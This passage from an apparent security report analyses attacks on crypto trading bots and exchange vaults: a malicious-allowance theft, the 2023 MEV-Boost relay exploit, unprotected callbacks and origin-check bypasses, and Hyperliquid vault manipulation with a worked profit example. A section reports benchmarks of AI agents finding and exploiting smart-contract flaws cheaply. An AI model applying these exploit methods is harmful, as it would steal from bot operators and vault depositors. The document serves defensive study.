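Several outlets reported a loss of $15 million, twice what investigators had traced. The higher figure came from an account on X that used the bot's name and offered a reward for returning the money.

The Block considers the account a likely impersonator. The account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promoting tokens and giveaways. A representative of the bot said in a 2023 interview that the bot had no public social media accounts. The Block found no security firm that had traced a loss of more than about $7.5 million.

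The higher figure of $15 million spread anyway. SC Media's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot loses $15 million in exploit* repeated it from another news site. BeInCrypto's *Ethereum MEV King “Jaredfromsubway” Speaks Out After Massive $15 Million Exploit* (2026) treated the posts as the operator's own. BlockSec also listed the loss as $15 million, although it had traced only about $7.5 million and attributed the rest to the operator's supposed claim.

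A message on the blockchain is better evidence of what the operator thought. Protos reports that after the theft, someone wrote to the attacker from the jaredfromsubway.eth address, which requires the address's private key. The message began "Well played", asked for 2,150 ether back within 48 hours, and threatened legal action otherwise.

Protos describes this as about half of the stolen money. The attacker had converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ether, so the request fits a loss of about $7.5 million. If the loss had been $15 million, half would have been about 4,300 ether. The attacker could have taken money from other contracts that nobody has linked to the theft, but the $15 million claim is not good evidence of that.

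The operator seems to have recovered nothing. The Block reported that the attacker had sent 1,000 ether through Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency harder to trace. CertiK later counted 3,000 ether sent that way, and another 1,422 exchanged for about $2.44 million in DAI, also a dollar token.

### The assumption that failed

The bot treated a completed wrapTo() call as proof that the allowance had been used up. A well-behaved wrapper does use it up, so the bot could have traded for years without this assumption causing a loss. The bot counted the profit from each trade, but BlockSec found that it never checked whether the wrapper had used the allowance and never cancelled what was left.

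Jaredfromsubway approved contracts that the attacker had written. In the usual theft involving approvals, users approve a contract they have reason to trust, and an attacker finds a flaw in it. The case also differs from attacks on bots whose contracts accept commands from strangers, because jaredfromsubway granted each approval as part of its own trading.

Martin puts more weight on the tokens' false names, arguing that most of the loss depended on the bot treating fWETH, fUSDC and fUSDT as the real assets. But the bot had to wrap real WETH to get fWETH, so its program handled the two as different tokens. The program wrongly relied on the wrapper to collect the tokens it had been allowed to take, and the same error could have occurred with an honestly named wrapper.

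False names can still serve as a warning, and Martin's scanner rated three of the fake tokens high-risk 18 to 25 hours before the sweep. Blockaid says it had also identified the attacker's contracts before the final theft. It sells Cosigner, a product that checks transactions before a system signs them, and says Cosigner would have blocked the first dangerous approval.

Both Martin and Blockaid have a commercial interest in this argument. The times Martin gives for his warnings are well before the large approvals. Blockaid's report does not give a time, so it is unclear how many approvals its warning could have stopped. Neither says how often their warnings wrongly flag harmless tokens, which matters to a bot that makes money by trading new tokens within seconds. Cosigner can also block every contract that is not on an approved list. That would have stopped this attack without any warning,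 but also kept the bot out of many profitable trades.

BlockSec recommends checking after each trade that the other contract has used its allowance, and cancelling anything left over. Because this treats any open allowance as a possible loss, the operator doesn't have to work out which tokens are malicious. The check has to happen during or immediately after the real trade. A check run only in simulation would probably have found no leftover allowances, because the attacker's switch would have been off.

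## Transactions reordered after the bot has committed

A sandwich bot is at risk between its purchase and its sale. It has paid for tokens it doesn't want, and it makes money only if the victim's purchase pushes the price up before the bot sells. The safest design would put all three trades into one Ethereum transaction, whose steps can all succeed or fail together, but the bot can't do this because the victim has already signed the middle trade as a separate transaction. The bot's purchase also can't check that the other two trades will follow, because they haven't happened yet.

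Bots therefore send the three trades as a bundle and rely on someone else to keep them together. On 2 April 2023, attackers separated the trades in several bots' bundles and took about $25 million. According to the US indictment, quoted in a defence brief, *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the bundles required the victim's trade to come immediately after the bot's purchase, and the bot's sale immediately after that. But the purchase was also a valid signed transaction on its own, so anyone who obtained it could put it in a block without the other two.

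### Who sees a bundle, and when

A bundle reaches the blockchain through MEV-Boost, open-source software from the research organisation Flashbots. Validators take turns proposing Ethereum's blocks, and MEV-Boost lets them sell specialist builders the right to fill a block. According to *MEV Ecosystem Evolution From Ethereum 1.0* (2024), about 90% of blocks used it by 2022.

| Party | What it does | What it sees |
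|---|---|---|
| Searcher (the bot's operator) | Finds an opportunity and sends a bundle to a builder | Public transactions and its own bundle |
| Builder | Combines bundles and public transactions into a block, and offers to pay the validator for using it | The whole block |
| Relay | Checks the block and the payment, then passes the offer to the validator | The whole block |
| Validator | Signs the header (a short summary) of the block that pays most | The header and the payment, and the transactions only after signing |

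The validator has to sign without seeing the transactions because it could otherwise copy the profitable trades or rearrange them. Once it has signed, the relay publishes the block and sends the validator a copy. A validator that signs two different blocks for the same turn can lose some or all of its deposit of 32 ether.

That penalty is small compared with the sums at stake in some blocks. At an exchange rate of about $2,000, the whole 32-ether deposit was worth about $64,000, and the attackers took nearly 400 times as much. The investment firm Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* acknowledges that losing the entire deposit may not deter a validator when the potential profit is very large.

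### How the attackers separated the trades

US prosecutors took two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, to trial, but it ended in a mistrial in November 2025. According to Yona's *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers*, the brothers did not deny what they had done but argued that it was legal.

The attack first required a turn to propose a block. Ethereum assigns these turns to validators at random, so running more validators brings more turns. CoinDesk (2024) reported that, according to the indictment, the brothers set up 16 validators. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that they used about 529.5 ether, and 16 deposits of 32 ether account for 512 of that. The brothers also allegedly sent test trades to learn what the bots would respond to.

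Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) and the indictment give the sequence:

1. The attackers sent eight bait purchases to the public mempool. At least some had unlimited slippage tolerance, so they would go through however bad the price became.
2. Several bots planned sandwich trades around the bait and sent bundles to a builder, builder0x69. The builder put them in a block and sent it to a relay, ultra sound.
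3. At 11:29 p.m. UTC on 2 April, the attackers' validator asked the relay for the block's header. The attackers set two of its fields to zero, which made it invalid, then signed it and sent it back.
4. The relay tried to publish the block. The network's computers rejected it because of the invalid header, but the relay still sent the attackers the full list of transactions.
5. The attackers built their own block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens, which took the money the bots had just paid in. The bots' own sales could no longer go through.

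BlockSec's *Harvesting MEV Bots by Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Flashbots Relay* (2024) explains that in the third step the attackers sent a valid signature on an invalid header. Prosecutors called this a "false signature". The relay checked the signature correctly but never confirmed that the validator had signed a usable block.

The invalid header also meant that the network had already rejected the relay's version of the block, so the attackers' version had no competition. If a validator signs a valid header and then publishes a different block, its version has to compete with the relay's, which has a head start.

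The attackers had to place the bait shortly before their turn to propose a block. If another validator had proposed the block containing the sandwich trades, the bots would probably have completed them and kept the profit. BlockSec found that the bait contract could reverse its purchase if no bot responded, so a failed attempt would have cost the attackers little.

The defence pointed to an apparent contradiction in the indictment. If the bundles' conditions prevented the purchases from running without the bait, the purchases should have failed when the attackers removed it. The conditions were probably instructions to the builder that the bots' purchases did not contain. The attackers built their own block, so nothing forced them to follow those instructions.

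### One bot's gain and loss

BlockSec traced one of the trades to a pool that held only 0.005 WETH and 4.5 units of a token called STG. The bait was an order to buy STG with about 0.35 WETH. To get ahead of it, the bot bought almost all the pool's STG, worth about $3, for 2,454.1 WETH, or about $5 million.

The table treats those 2,454.1 WETH as the bot's whole balance and leaves out network fees and payments to the builder.

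| Step | Promised order | Actual order |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's starting balance | 2,454.10 WETH | 2,454.10 WETH |
| Bot buys | Holds 4.5 STG | Holds 4.5 STG |
| Attacker trades | Buys with 0.35 WETH and gets almost no STG | Sells 158 STG for 2,454.10 WETH |
| Bot sells | Receives about 2,454.45 WETH | No sale, as the pool is almost empty |
| Bot's result | Gain of about 0.35 WETH ($700) | Loss of 2,454.10 WETH ($5 million), less $3 of STG |

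The attacker's 158 STG were worth about $105 at the same price, which was still far more than necessary. If the pool used the usual constant-product formula with a 0.3% fee, a single STG would have bought all but about 0.02 of the WETH.

The bot also didn't need to risk $5 million to earn $700. Under the same formula, spending 3.5 WETH on the first purchase would have earned the same profit to within a cent, because that was enough to buy nearly all the STG in the pool. The bot would then have lost about $7,000 when the bundle was broken. An ordinary slippage limit on the bait transaction would have capped the bot's purchase, but the bait had none. The bot probably spent the extra money for the last fraction of a cent because its sizing rule treated money in a bundle as safe.

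Accounts differ on how liquid the tokens were. Flashbots said the pools had relatively high liquidity, while the pseudonymous researcher Hasu called it very low in Blockworks' *$25M MEV Exploit Teaches a Valuable Lesson About Relay Providers*. BlockSec's figures support Hasu, at least for the STG pool. The defence says the tokens traded widely on several exchanges, which could also be true, since a token can trade heavily elsewhere while one pool is nearly empty. The bot could have sold its STG on another exchange, but for only about $3.

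CertiK's *MEV Bot Incident Analysis* (2023) counts eight attack transactions against five bots, with a total loss of just over $25 million. The indictment names three victims, possibly because one trader can run several bots. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* also puts the loss at about $25 million and says the theft took about 12 seconds. Flashbots and BlockSec estimate the loss at around $20 million. The attackers took wrapped ether, wrapped bitcoin and three dollar-pegged tokens, so part of the gap may come from how each source valued them.

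Hasu said that stealing the bots' ordinary profits would have brought in only a trivial amount. The relay's fault exposed the transactions, but the loss was so large because the bait had led the bots to put millions of dollars into nearly empty pools.

### The repair and its cost in delay

Most relays ran software with the same fault. The ultra sound team switched off its relay at 7:47 a.m. UTC on 3 April, more than eight hours after the attack, and Flashbots released a patch at 10:06 a.m. A patched relay sends the transactions to the validator only after successfully publishing the block. The patch also delayed the relay's reply by a second, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M* (2023).

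For the patch to work, relay operators also had to make their block-publishing software check a block before passing it on. That software normally passes a block on before checking it, so a relay could have counted an invalid block as published.

That evening, the ultra sound and Flashbots teams found another weakness. A validator with two turns in a row could ask for a block at the end of its first turn, too late for the network to accept it, and then use the bots' transactions in its second turn. Relays began refusing to hand over a block more than two seconds into a turn. When honest validators started missing their turns, the relays raised the limit to three seconds. Flashbots admitted that a relay cannot tell an honest validator with a slow connection from a malicious one that is deliberately late.

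Delays matter because, four seconds into each 12-second turn, other validators vote for the newest block they have seen. If a validator returns its signed header after three seconds and the relay then spends more than a second on checks, most validators will not have seen the block when they vote, and the next validator may discard it.

In the days after the attack, relays added several checks and a random delay of up to half a second. In the worst hour, the network discarded 13 blocks, or 4.3%, about five times the normal rate. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) reports that late proposals had previously caused about one missed block an hour, and now caused several. The patches caused only part of the increase, because some validators had also just installed software that discarded late blocks more readily. Relays later removed the random delay and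 rolled back other changes.

The attacker then reported a further weakness. *Disclosure* (Miller, 2023) describes emails from someone who proved control of the attacker's account and asked Flashbots to call them "low-carb-crusader". Relays would hand over a block before the validator's turn began, but some of the network's computers would not pass the block on until then. The validator could use the delay to build a rival block and send it to well-placed computers. Relays now wait until the turn begins, and Flashbots found no sign in its own relay's records that anyone had used the method.

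### Promises that bots still depend on

A validator can still sign a valid header, receive the transactions and try to publish a different block first. The relay's head start makes this harder than it was in April 2023, and the validator risks its deposit. But Paradigm warned after the repairs that relays remained exposed to this attack. One proposal was to build the relay's function into Ethereum itself, although Paradigm noted that a version of that design was vulnerable to the same kind of race.

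A bot's operator also has to trust the builder's software and whoever controls it, because in 2026 that software still has to read a bundle to put it in a block. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023) explains that builders promise not to trade ahead of the transactions in a bundle or take the bundle apart. Builders can also make mistakes. In August 2023, Flashbots disclosed that its builder had included failed transactions in blocks.

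Bots on some newer networks that run on top of Ethereum have no such promise. These networks keep pending transactions in a private pool, and a single operator decides their order. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) found that bots there could only improve their chances of getting trades into the same block, for example by adjusting fees or sending several copies. It also found no sustained or economically significant sandwich attacks on the networks it studied. The lack of bundles may be one reason, but the private pools also hide potential victims from the bots.

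The bots in the 2023 attack were safe only as long as the relay's software worked as promised. Their operators could have simulated every bundle correctly and still missed the danger, because the simulation would have run the three trades in the promised order. Testing the bot alone would not have revealed the fault, but an operator could have looked for it in the relay's code, which was public.

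Operators may also struggle to recover money lost through defects in someone else's code. In *Crypto Experts React to Recent SDNY Ethereum Fraud Indictment* (Vullo, Payne and colleagues, 2024), Justin Herring, a lawyer and former prosecutor, points out that no single company may be responsible for open-source software such as MEV-Boost. If nobody is liable, users bear the loss unless they can recover it from the attacker.

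## Bot contracts that accept orders from strangers

The bots in the April 2023 attack lost money because of a fault in the relay's software. A bot's own contract can have a simpler fault that lets a stranger call it and transfer out its tokens. The operator can't prevent this by blocking all outside calls, because exchanges and lenders have to call the contract in the middle of a trade.

### Why the contract has to accept outside calls

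A callback is a call that one contract makes to another to finish something the second contract asked for. Yang and colleagues give the example of Uniswap V3, an exchange made up of liquidity pools. When a bot's contract asks a pool for a swap, the pool calls a particular function in the bot's contract at the end of the swap. That function must pay the pool the tokens the bot owes.

Flash loans also use callbacks. The lender sends the tokens and then calls the borrower's contract, which trades with them and pays them back in the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction fails and the loan never happens.

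The callback function therefore has to accept calls from outside and be able to spend the bot's tokens. If it doesn't check who is calling, a stranger can call it and name their own address as the recipient. The contract then sends its tokens to the stranger, or approves the stranger to take them later. Ethereum treats either action as valid because the order came from the contract that owns the tokens.

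### The 0xbad bot

On 27 September 2022, a trader tried to exchange $1.85 million of cUSDC, a token that represents a deposit of USDC, in a pool with too little liquidity. The trader received about $500. A bot known as 0xbad, after the first characters of its address, exploited the distorted prices and made 804 WETH, or about $1 million.

Soon afterwards, an attacker took about 1,101 WETH, worth about $1.46 million, from the bot. This was more than the bot had just made, so the attacker must also have taken WETH the bot already held. *Hack Analysis*, an article by gmhacker.eth for the bug-bounty company Immunefi, puts the theft 30 minutes after the bot's gain, while CryptoSlate's *This MEV bot gained and lost over $1M in 1 hour* puts it an hour after.

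0xbad took flash loans from dYdX, a cryptocurrency exchange and lender. Its contract checked that the immediate caller was either its owner or dYdX's lending contract. But dYdX let any user send a message through the lending contract to any other contract, without borrowing anything. The attacker sent instructions to 0xbad this way, and it accepted them because they came from the lending contract.

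Code published by Santander Security Research shows that the lending contract also passed on the address of whoever had made the request. 0xbad's contract ignored this address. If it had compared the address with its own, it could have rejected the attacker's call.

The bot's contract then followed the instructions in the message. Like many bots, 0xbad received much of its trading plan from outside, including which exchanges to call and in what order. gmhacker.eth tested how an attacker could exploit this, using a private copy of the blockchain. They copied the instructions from one of the bot's past trades and replaced the exchanges' addresses with the address of a contract they had written.

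The bot's contract automatically approved the false exchange to take its WETH, as it would for a real one. The false exchange returned believable trading results, so the transaction finished normally, and gmhacker.eth could then collect all the WETH. The real attacker instead instructed the bot's contract directly to approve the attacker's contract, according to CertiK's *MEV Bot OxBAD... Incident Analysis*.

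0xbad had used the same callback in earlier trades, so the flaw probably existed before the bot's large gain. The gain may have drawn the attacker's attention, or the attacker may already have known about the flaw and waited for the balance to grow.

### Origin and immediate caller

A contract on Ethereum can look up two addresses to identify who is behind a call. The origin is the account that started the transaction, and it stays the same however many contracts the transaction passes through. The immediate caller is the account or contract making the current call, so it changes at each step.

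Many bots check only the origin. This looks safe because nobody else can sign a transaction from the operator's account, and it allows any exchange to call back during the operator's own trades. But it also admits every other contract that takes part in the trade. Suppose an attacker has written a token that calls the bot's contract whenever someone transfers it:

| Step | Origin | Immediate caller |
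|---|---|---|
| Operator calls the bot's contract to start a trade | Operator | Operator |
| Bot's contract asks a pool for a swap | Operator | Bot's contract |
| Pool transfers the attacker's token | Operator | Pool |
| Attacker's token orders the bot's contract to send its WETH | Operator | Attacker's token |

The origin is the operator in the last step, just as in the first, so the bot's contract sends the WETH.

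This is an example of the confused-deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them. The security firm ChainSecurity applies the term to off-chain programs that hold cryptographic keys, which attackers can mislead with fake records of blockchain events. In the table, the deputy is the bot's contract. In the 0xbad attack, dYdX's lending contract was a deputy too. It had permission to call the bot and did so on a stranger's behalf, so 0xbad's check of its immediate caller did not stop the attack.

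An operator also can't simply write one permitted caller into the contract, because each Uniswap pool is a separate contract with its own address. But the bot's contract can reliably recognise a Uniswap V3 pool. It can calculate the pool's address from the two tokens, the fee and the address of the contract that creates the pools, then compare the result with the caller's address.

This calculation uses 449 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, while an origin check uses about 8. Yang and colleagues estimate that a bot making 10,000 trades a month would use 4.5 million units on the better check and 80,000 on the origin check. At a price of 10 billionths of an ether per unit, and with ether at $2,000, the extra gas costs about $88 a month. The real attacks they found cost victims an average of about $26,500 each, which would cover the extra gas for about 25 years.

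A contract that holds almost nothing may not need to check who is giving it orders. Yang and colleagues reported an unprotected contract to the trading service 1inch, which replied that the contract held only tokens left over from completed trades and that users' assets were safe.

### How SKANF searches for the flaw

Yang and colleagues built a tool called SKANF to find contracts that an outsider could order to hand over tokens. It needs only the compiled code and works in three stages:

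1. **Recovering the program's structure.** An obfuscated contract may calculate where to jump next while it runs, which ordinary analysis tools cannot follow. Ethereum requires a marker at every place a program can jump to, so SKANF collects the markers and replaces each hidden jump with a list of possible destinations.
2. **Finding dangerous calls.** SKANF uses symbolic execution, a technique that treats parts of the input as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a given instruction. It starts from inputs in the bot's past transactions, since these already lead to token transfers. It then traces whether a caller's input could determine the token, the recipient and the amount.
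3. **Testing an exploit.** SKANF builds a transaction that should take the tokens and runs it on a private copy of the blockchain.

SKANF flagged 1,046 of the 6,554 bots when it used past transactions, but only 738 without them, partly because the analysis often ran out of time. Mythril, an older tool, flagged 576, but Yang and colleagues could trigger the suspicious call in only 83 of those.

SKANF produced working exploits for 394 bots. Of these, 141 required the operator to start the transaction, so an attacker would have needed bait. The other 253 did not, which suggests a stranger could have called them directly.

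Yang and colleagues put the potential losses at $10.6 million, but that figure uses the highest balance each vulnerable contract ever held. On 5 June 2025, the same exploits would have taken about $566,000. Both figures count only seven major tokens.

The 652 flagged bots without a working exploit may or may not be safe. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of them by hand. In 65, an exploit would have had to pass through several other calls, each needing precise inputs. In the other 35, the software SKANF is built on had probably failed to work out the right inputs.

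SKANF also misses some flaws. It analyses only the most common type of call between contracts, and only thefts of tokens that follow Ethereum's common standard. 0xbad kept its trading logic in a second contract and ran it with a different type of call, so SKANF might have missed its flaw. In another contract, SKANF did not detect that an attacker could choose the recipient indirectly, by supplying the address of a contract that returned the recipient's address. The tool also does not check for approvals that a bot grants on purpose, such as those behind jaredfromsubway's loss.

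### Attacks that had already happened

To find real attacks, Yang and colleagues searched 65.8 million transactions sent to the same bots between January 2021 and May 2025. They looked for cases where a contract that a bot had never dealt with called it, and tokens then left the bot or the bot approved their transfer. This left 164,404 candidates. They kept only those in which an unexpected contract had called one of the bot's callback functions, and checked the remaining 104 by hand.

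All 104 were attacks. They hit 36 bots and took $2.76 million in total, with the largest taking 250 ether, or $636,000. Only three of the attacks were already publicly known. The attackers got past the origin checks by using a malicious token in 101 cases and a malicious pool in the other three.

The real total is higher, because the 0xbad attack took more than twice as much as the largest attack in the sample and so cannot be one of the 104. The search probably missed it because the bot had often dealt with dYdX before. For the same reason, the sample doesn't show how common origin-check attacks are compared with other kinds.

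SKANF flagged 27 of the 36 victims. Yang and colleagues estimate that operators could have avoided $2.45 million of the losses by using it beforehand and acting on its warnings.

Some operators now reject tokens that behave in non-standard ways, but attackers have found a way around this. A service called BackRunMe tells bots about trading opportunities, and the bots must pay part of their profit to an address chosen by whoever supplied the opportunity. In one attack, that address belonged to a malicious contract, which the payment triggered to call back into the bot and take its tokens. Screening tokens would not have helped, because the trade used only ordinary ones.

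### Why hidden code did not protect the bots

None of the 36 victims had published its source code, and 14 (39%) had also obfuscated their compiled code, compared with about 12% of all bots in the study. SKANF flagged 32% of the obfuscated bots and 14% of the rest. This does not prove that obfuscation makes a bot less safe, because the most active bots are obfuscated more often and may also hold more money or have more complicated code.

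Obfuscation can, however, hide a flaw from the owner. In July 2024, an attacker used a token called Destroyer Inu to take 22 ether, worth about $51,000, from an obfuscated bot. The attacker had found a routine in the bot's contract that would send any amount of any token to any address given in the input. Only an origin check protected it. The analysis tool Mythril reported the origin check as a low risk and missed the routine behind it.

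A bot's past transactions also reveal much of what its owner tries to hide. None of the decompilers gmhacker.eth tried could fully interpret 0xbad's trading logic, and a first attempt with an empty message failed. But gmhacker.eth could see from the bot's old trades what a valid message looked like, and adjusted a copy until it worked.

An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of a bot's contract as many times as they like without being noticed. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that Ethereum gives the same result whenever the starting state and transactions are the same, and that anyone can copy live contracts into an isolated environment. An exploit that works there will usually work on the real network if nothing relevant has changed.

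### What AI systems can find, and at what cost

Until recently, studying a contract this closely took a skilled person's time, which gave some protection to bots with small balances. AI agents are making the work cheaper. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, tested ten models on contracts that attackers had already exploited. They separately analysed contracts exploited after a model's training data ended, because the model was less likely to have read about those attacks. Three models together exploited 55.8% of these contracts, taking a simulated $4.6 million.

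They also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

AI models have improved quickly since. On EVMbench, a test based on about 120 flaws from security audits, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting flaws, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Finding flaws was harder, and the best model detected 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

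*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more realistic conditions, using 541 real incidents and copies of the blockchain as it stood at the time of each. For 21% of the contracts, only compiled code was available. The best-scoring agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, correctly identified both the type of flaw and the function containing it in 37.5% of cases. When told both, it scored 43.7% at exploiting the flaw, at an average cost of $2.39 per case. Models were worse at detecting flaws in incidents from 2025 onwards, probably because their training data described some of the older attacks. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 36.3% to 20.9%.

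Hiding source code slows these systems down but doesn't stop them. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain the flaws in 341 vulnerable contracts, first with the source code and then with only the compiled code. Each cost in the table is their estimate of a model's total cost divided by its number of correct explanations.

| Model | Correct with source | Correct without source | Cost per correct answer with source | Cost per correct answer without source |
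|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0% | 13.5% | $1.05 | $7.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2% | 9.1% | $0.44 | $1.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 7.3% | $2.95 | $7.78 |

Every contract in this test had a flaw, so an attacker searching among mostly sound contracts would pay much more for each success. Xiao and colleagues paid $1,738 for each flaw GPT-5 found.

Huang, Ji and colleagues also tried splitting a contract across several addresses while keeping its source code public, so that a model had to work out how the parts fitted together. GPT-5.5's success rate fell to 3.5%. When the researchers explained the arrangement, the rate rose to 9.4%, about the same as when the model had no source code. This defence, too, is weaker against an attacker who knows about it.

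At $1.22 per contract, checking all 6,554 bots in Yang and colleagues' study would cost about $8,000, less than a third of the average loss in the attacks they found, so one successful attack could pay for the whole search. This is a rough estimate, because the $1.22 figure comes from contracts with published source code, and an attacker who found a flaw might still have to build bait. But it suggests that a small balance or unpublished code is no longer a good reason to expect attackers to ignore a bot.

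Operators can use the same systems to check their own contracts, for which they have the source code and can supply realistic test trades. They should probably not rely on an agent to fix the flaws it finds. In *CyberChainBench*, the agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 23.4% of cases in producing a patch that both blocked the attack and kept normal transactions working.

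## Trading vaults forced to take losing positions

Some trading systems take over strangers' losing positions by design. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain, has a pooled vault called the Hyperliquidity Provider (HLP), where anyone can deposit USDC. According to Hyperliquid's *Protocol vaults*, the vault makes markets on the exchange and carries out liquidations. Hyperliquid provides the automated strategies, and depositors share the gains and losses.

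Taking over other traders' positions usually pays well. Loke's *How Hyperliquid's HLP Vault Turns Market Chaos Into Profit* puts the vault's total profit at $136.9 million between May 2023 and June 2026. The vault earned about $40 million of that in one weekend during a market-wide crash in October 2025. But it takes over positions by a fixed rule, so a trader can build a position that is likely to lose money and then leave the vault to take it over.

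### How a position passes to the vault

The positions are in perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. As *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains, traders put up margin, a deposit of collateral, instead of the position's full value, and regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Leverage is the position's value divided by the margin. A trader with $1,000 of margin and a $10,000 position has 10x leverage, and a 10% price move against the trader would use up the whole deposit.

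The exchange tries to close the position before that happens. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, liquidation starts when the trader's equity falls below the maintenance margin, which is half the margin needed to open the position at the asset's maximum leverage. For a single position, the condition is:

C + s × q × (P − P₀) < q × P / (2L)

C is the margin, q is the number of tokens, P₀ is the price at which the trader opened the position and P is the current price. L is the maximum leverage, and s is 1 for a long position and −1 for a short one. The left side is the trader's equity. The right side ranges from 1.25% of the position's value, for assets with 40x maximum leverage, to 16.7% for those with 3x.

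The exchange's software first tries to close the position through the order book. If that fails and equity drops below two-thirds of the maintenance margin, the vault can take over the position and keep the remaining margin to cover the cost of closing it. That margin is a percentage of the position's value, so it may be too small if the position is large for its market.

Hyperliquid publishes these rules and runs them on a blockchain that anyone can read, so a trader can calculate the price at which the vault will take over a losing position.

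### The ether position of March 2025

On 12 March 2025, the vault took over a position that a trader would have struggled to sell at a profit. The trader had deposited $15.23 million and built a long position of 160,234 ether, worth $306.85 million, according to The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* (2025). Hyperliquid allowed 50x leverage on ether at the time.

Arkham's *Hyperliquid Whale Passes $4M Loss to HLP Vault* (2025) describes how the trader's ether position gained value as other traders copied it and short sellers closed their positions. Selling that much ether would have pushed the price back down, so the trader withdrew collateral instead. This raised the liquidation price until the exchange liquidated the position at $1,915. By then the trader had taken out $17.09 million, for a profit of $1.86 million. The vault lost about $4 million closing the position.

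Together, the trader and the vault lost about $2.1 million. If all of the vault's loss came from this position, the trader would have lost about $2.1 million by selling at the prices the vault got. Under the current formula, the vault takes over a position with 50x maximum leverage when the margin falls below 0.67% of the position's value, so the vault's cushion would have been about $2 million at most.

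Hyperliquid said there had been no exploit, and the withdrawals did not break its rules. The loss was about 1% of the vault's $451 million, but depositors withdrew more than $130 million over the next day.

Hyperliquid responded by cutting maximum leverage to 40x on bitcoin and 25x on ether. It also limited withdrawals. Under the Hyperliquid margin rules, traders can withdraw unrealised profit only if the remaining margin meets this requirement:

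Required margin = max(initial margin, 10% of the value of all open positions)

The trader would have had to leave $30.7 million in the account for a $306.85 million position, twice what they had deposited. The vault would then have taken over the position only after the price had moved a long way against it.

The limit may have been stricter at first, since the research firm Four Pillars gives it as 20%. *Margin Management*, a community guide, lists the 10% limit but also says that a position with 20x leverage must lose 18.3% after the last withdrawal before liquidation. The 18.3% figure fits a 20% limit, because at 20x the vault takes over when margin falls to about 1.7% of the position's value, and 20 minus 1.7 is 18.3. With a 10% limit, the loss would be only about 8.3%.

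### The JELLY short

Limiting withdrawals does not stop an attacker who can move the price. Two weeks later, someone moved the price of JELLY, a token whose entire supply was worth about $10 million. A trader had used a similar method in the 2022 Mango Markets case, pushing up the price of a thinly traded token to profit from perpetual futures.

Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) traces the attack to three accounts. One opened a $4.1 million short position, and the other two opened long positions of $2.15 million and $1.9 million. Gains on one side almost offset losses on the other, so the attacker had little to lose from a price move until the short passed to the vault.

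Arkham attributes the liquidation to the rising price, while OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025) reports that the trader withdrew margin from the short. Both probably contributed, because with less margin, a smaller price rise would trigger liquidation. The order book had too few sellers to close the short, so the vault took it over.

Meanwhile, an address on the Solana blockchain bought large amounts of the JELLY token. Few people were offering it for sale, and OAK Research says the purchases raised the price by about 250%. Other traders also bought, expecting the price to rise further, and the exchanges Binance and OKX listed JELLY perpetuals during the squeeze.

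The vault was now short 392 million tokens, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025). Each one-cent rise in the price cost it another $3.92 million. Its unrealised loss peaked at between $12 million and $13.5 million.

Hyperliquid's validators, who run its blockchain, then voted unanimously to delist JELLY perpetuals. They settled all positions at $0.0095, the price at which the attacker had opened the short, instead of the market price. The vault ended with a gain of about $703,000.

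The attacker had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn $6.26 million, leaving about $900,000 in the two long accounts. The attacker would lose about $10,000 on Hyperliquid if they recovered that money, or about $900,000 if they lost access to it. Neither figure includes any profit or loss on tokens bought elsewhere.

If JELLY's total value had reached $150 million, the vault would have lost roughly $55 million, because its short covered about 40% of the supply. Rekt's *Hyperliquidate II*, an anonymous critique, put the whole vault at $230 million, so some users' fear that it would lose everything at that point was probably too pessimistic. However, the price could have kept rising past that level.

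Hyperliquid had a last safeguard called auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions to cover losses on the other side. According to OAK Research, it did not activate because the exchange measured the loss against all of HLP's money instead of the part used for liquidations. The $12 million loss was only about 5% of HLP's $230 million.

### When giving up the margin pays

Suppose a token trades at $1 and the exchange allows 10x leverage. An attacker uses one account to short 10 million tokens, with $1 million of margin, and a second account to take the matching long position. The attacker then buys the token on other exchanges to push up its price.

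Liquidation starts at about $1.048. The order book has too few sellers, so the vault takes over the short at about $1.065, and the attacker keeps buying until the price reaches $1.30. The table shows each side's profit or loss, excluding the cost of moving the price.

| Token price | Short account | Vault | Long account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.065 | −$1.00 million | +$0.35 million | +$0.65 million |
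| $1.30 | −$1.00 million | −$2.00 million | +$3.00 million |

The attacker gives up $1 million of margin to gain $3 million. Such a large long position would normally be hard to sell at the raised price, but the vault has to buy 10 million tokens to close its short, which gives the attacker a buyer.

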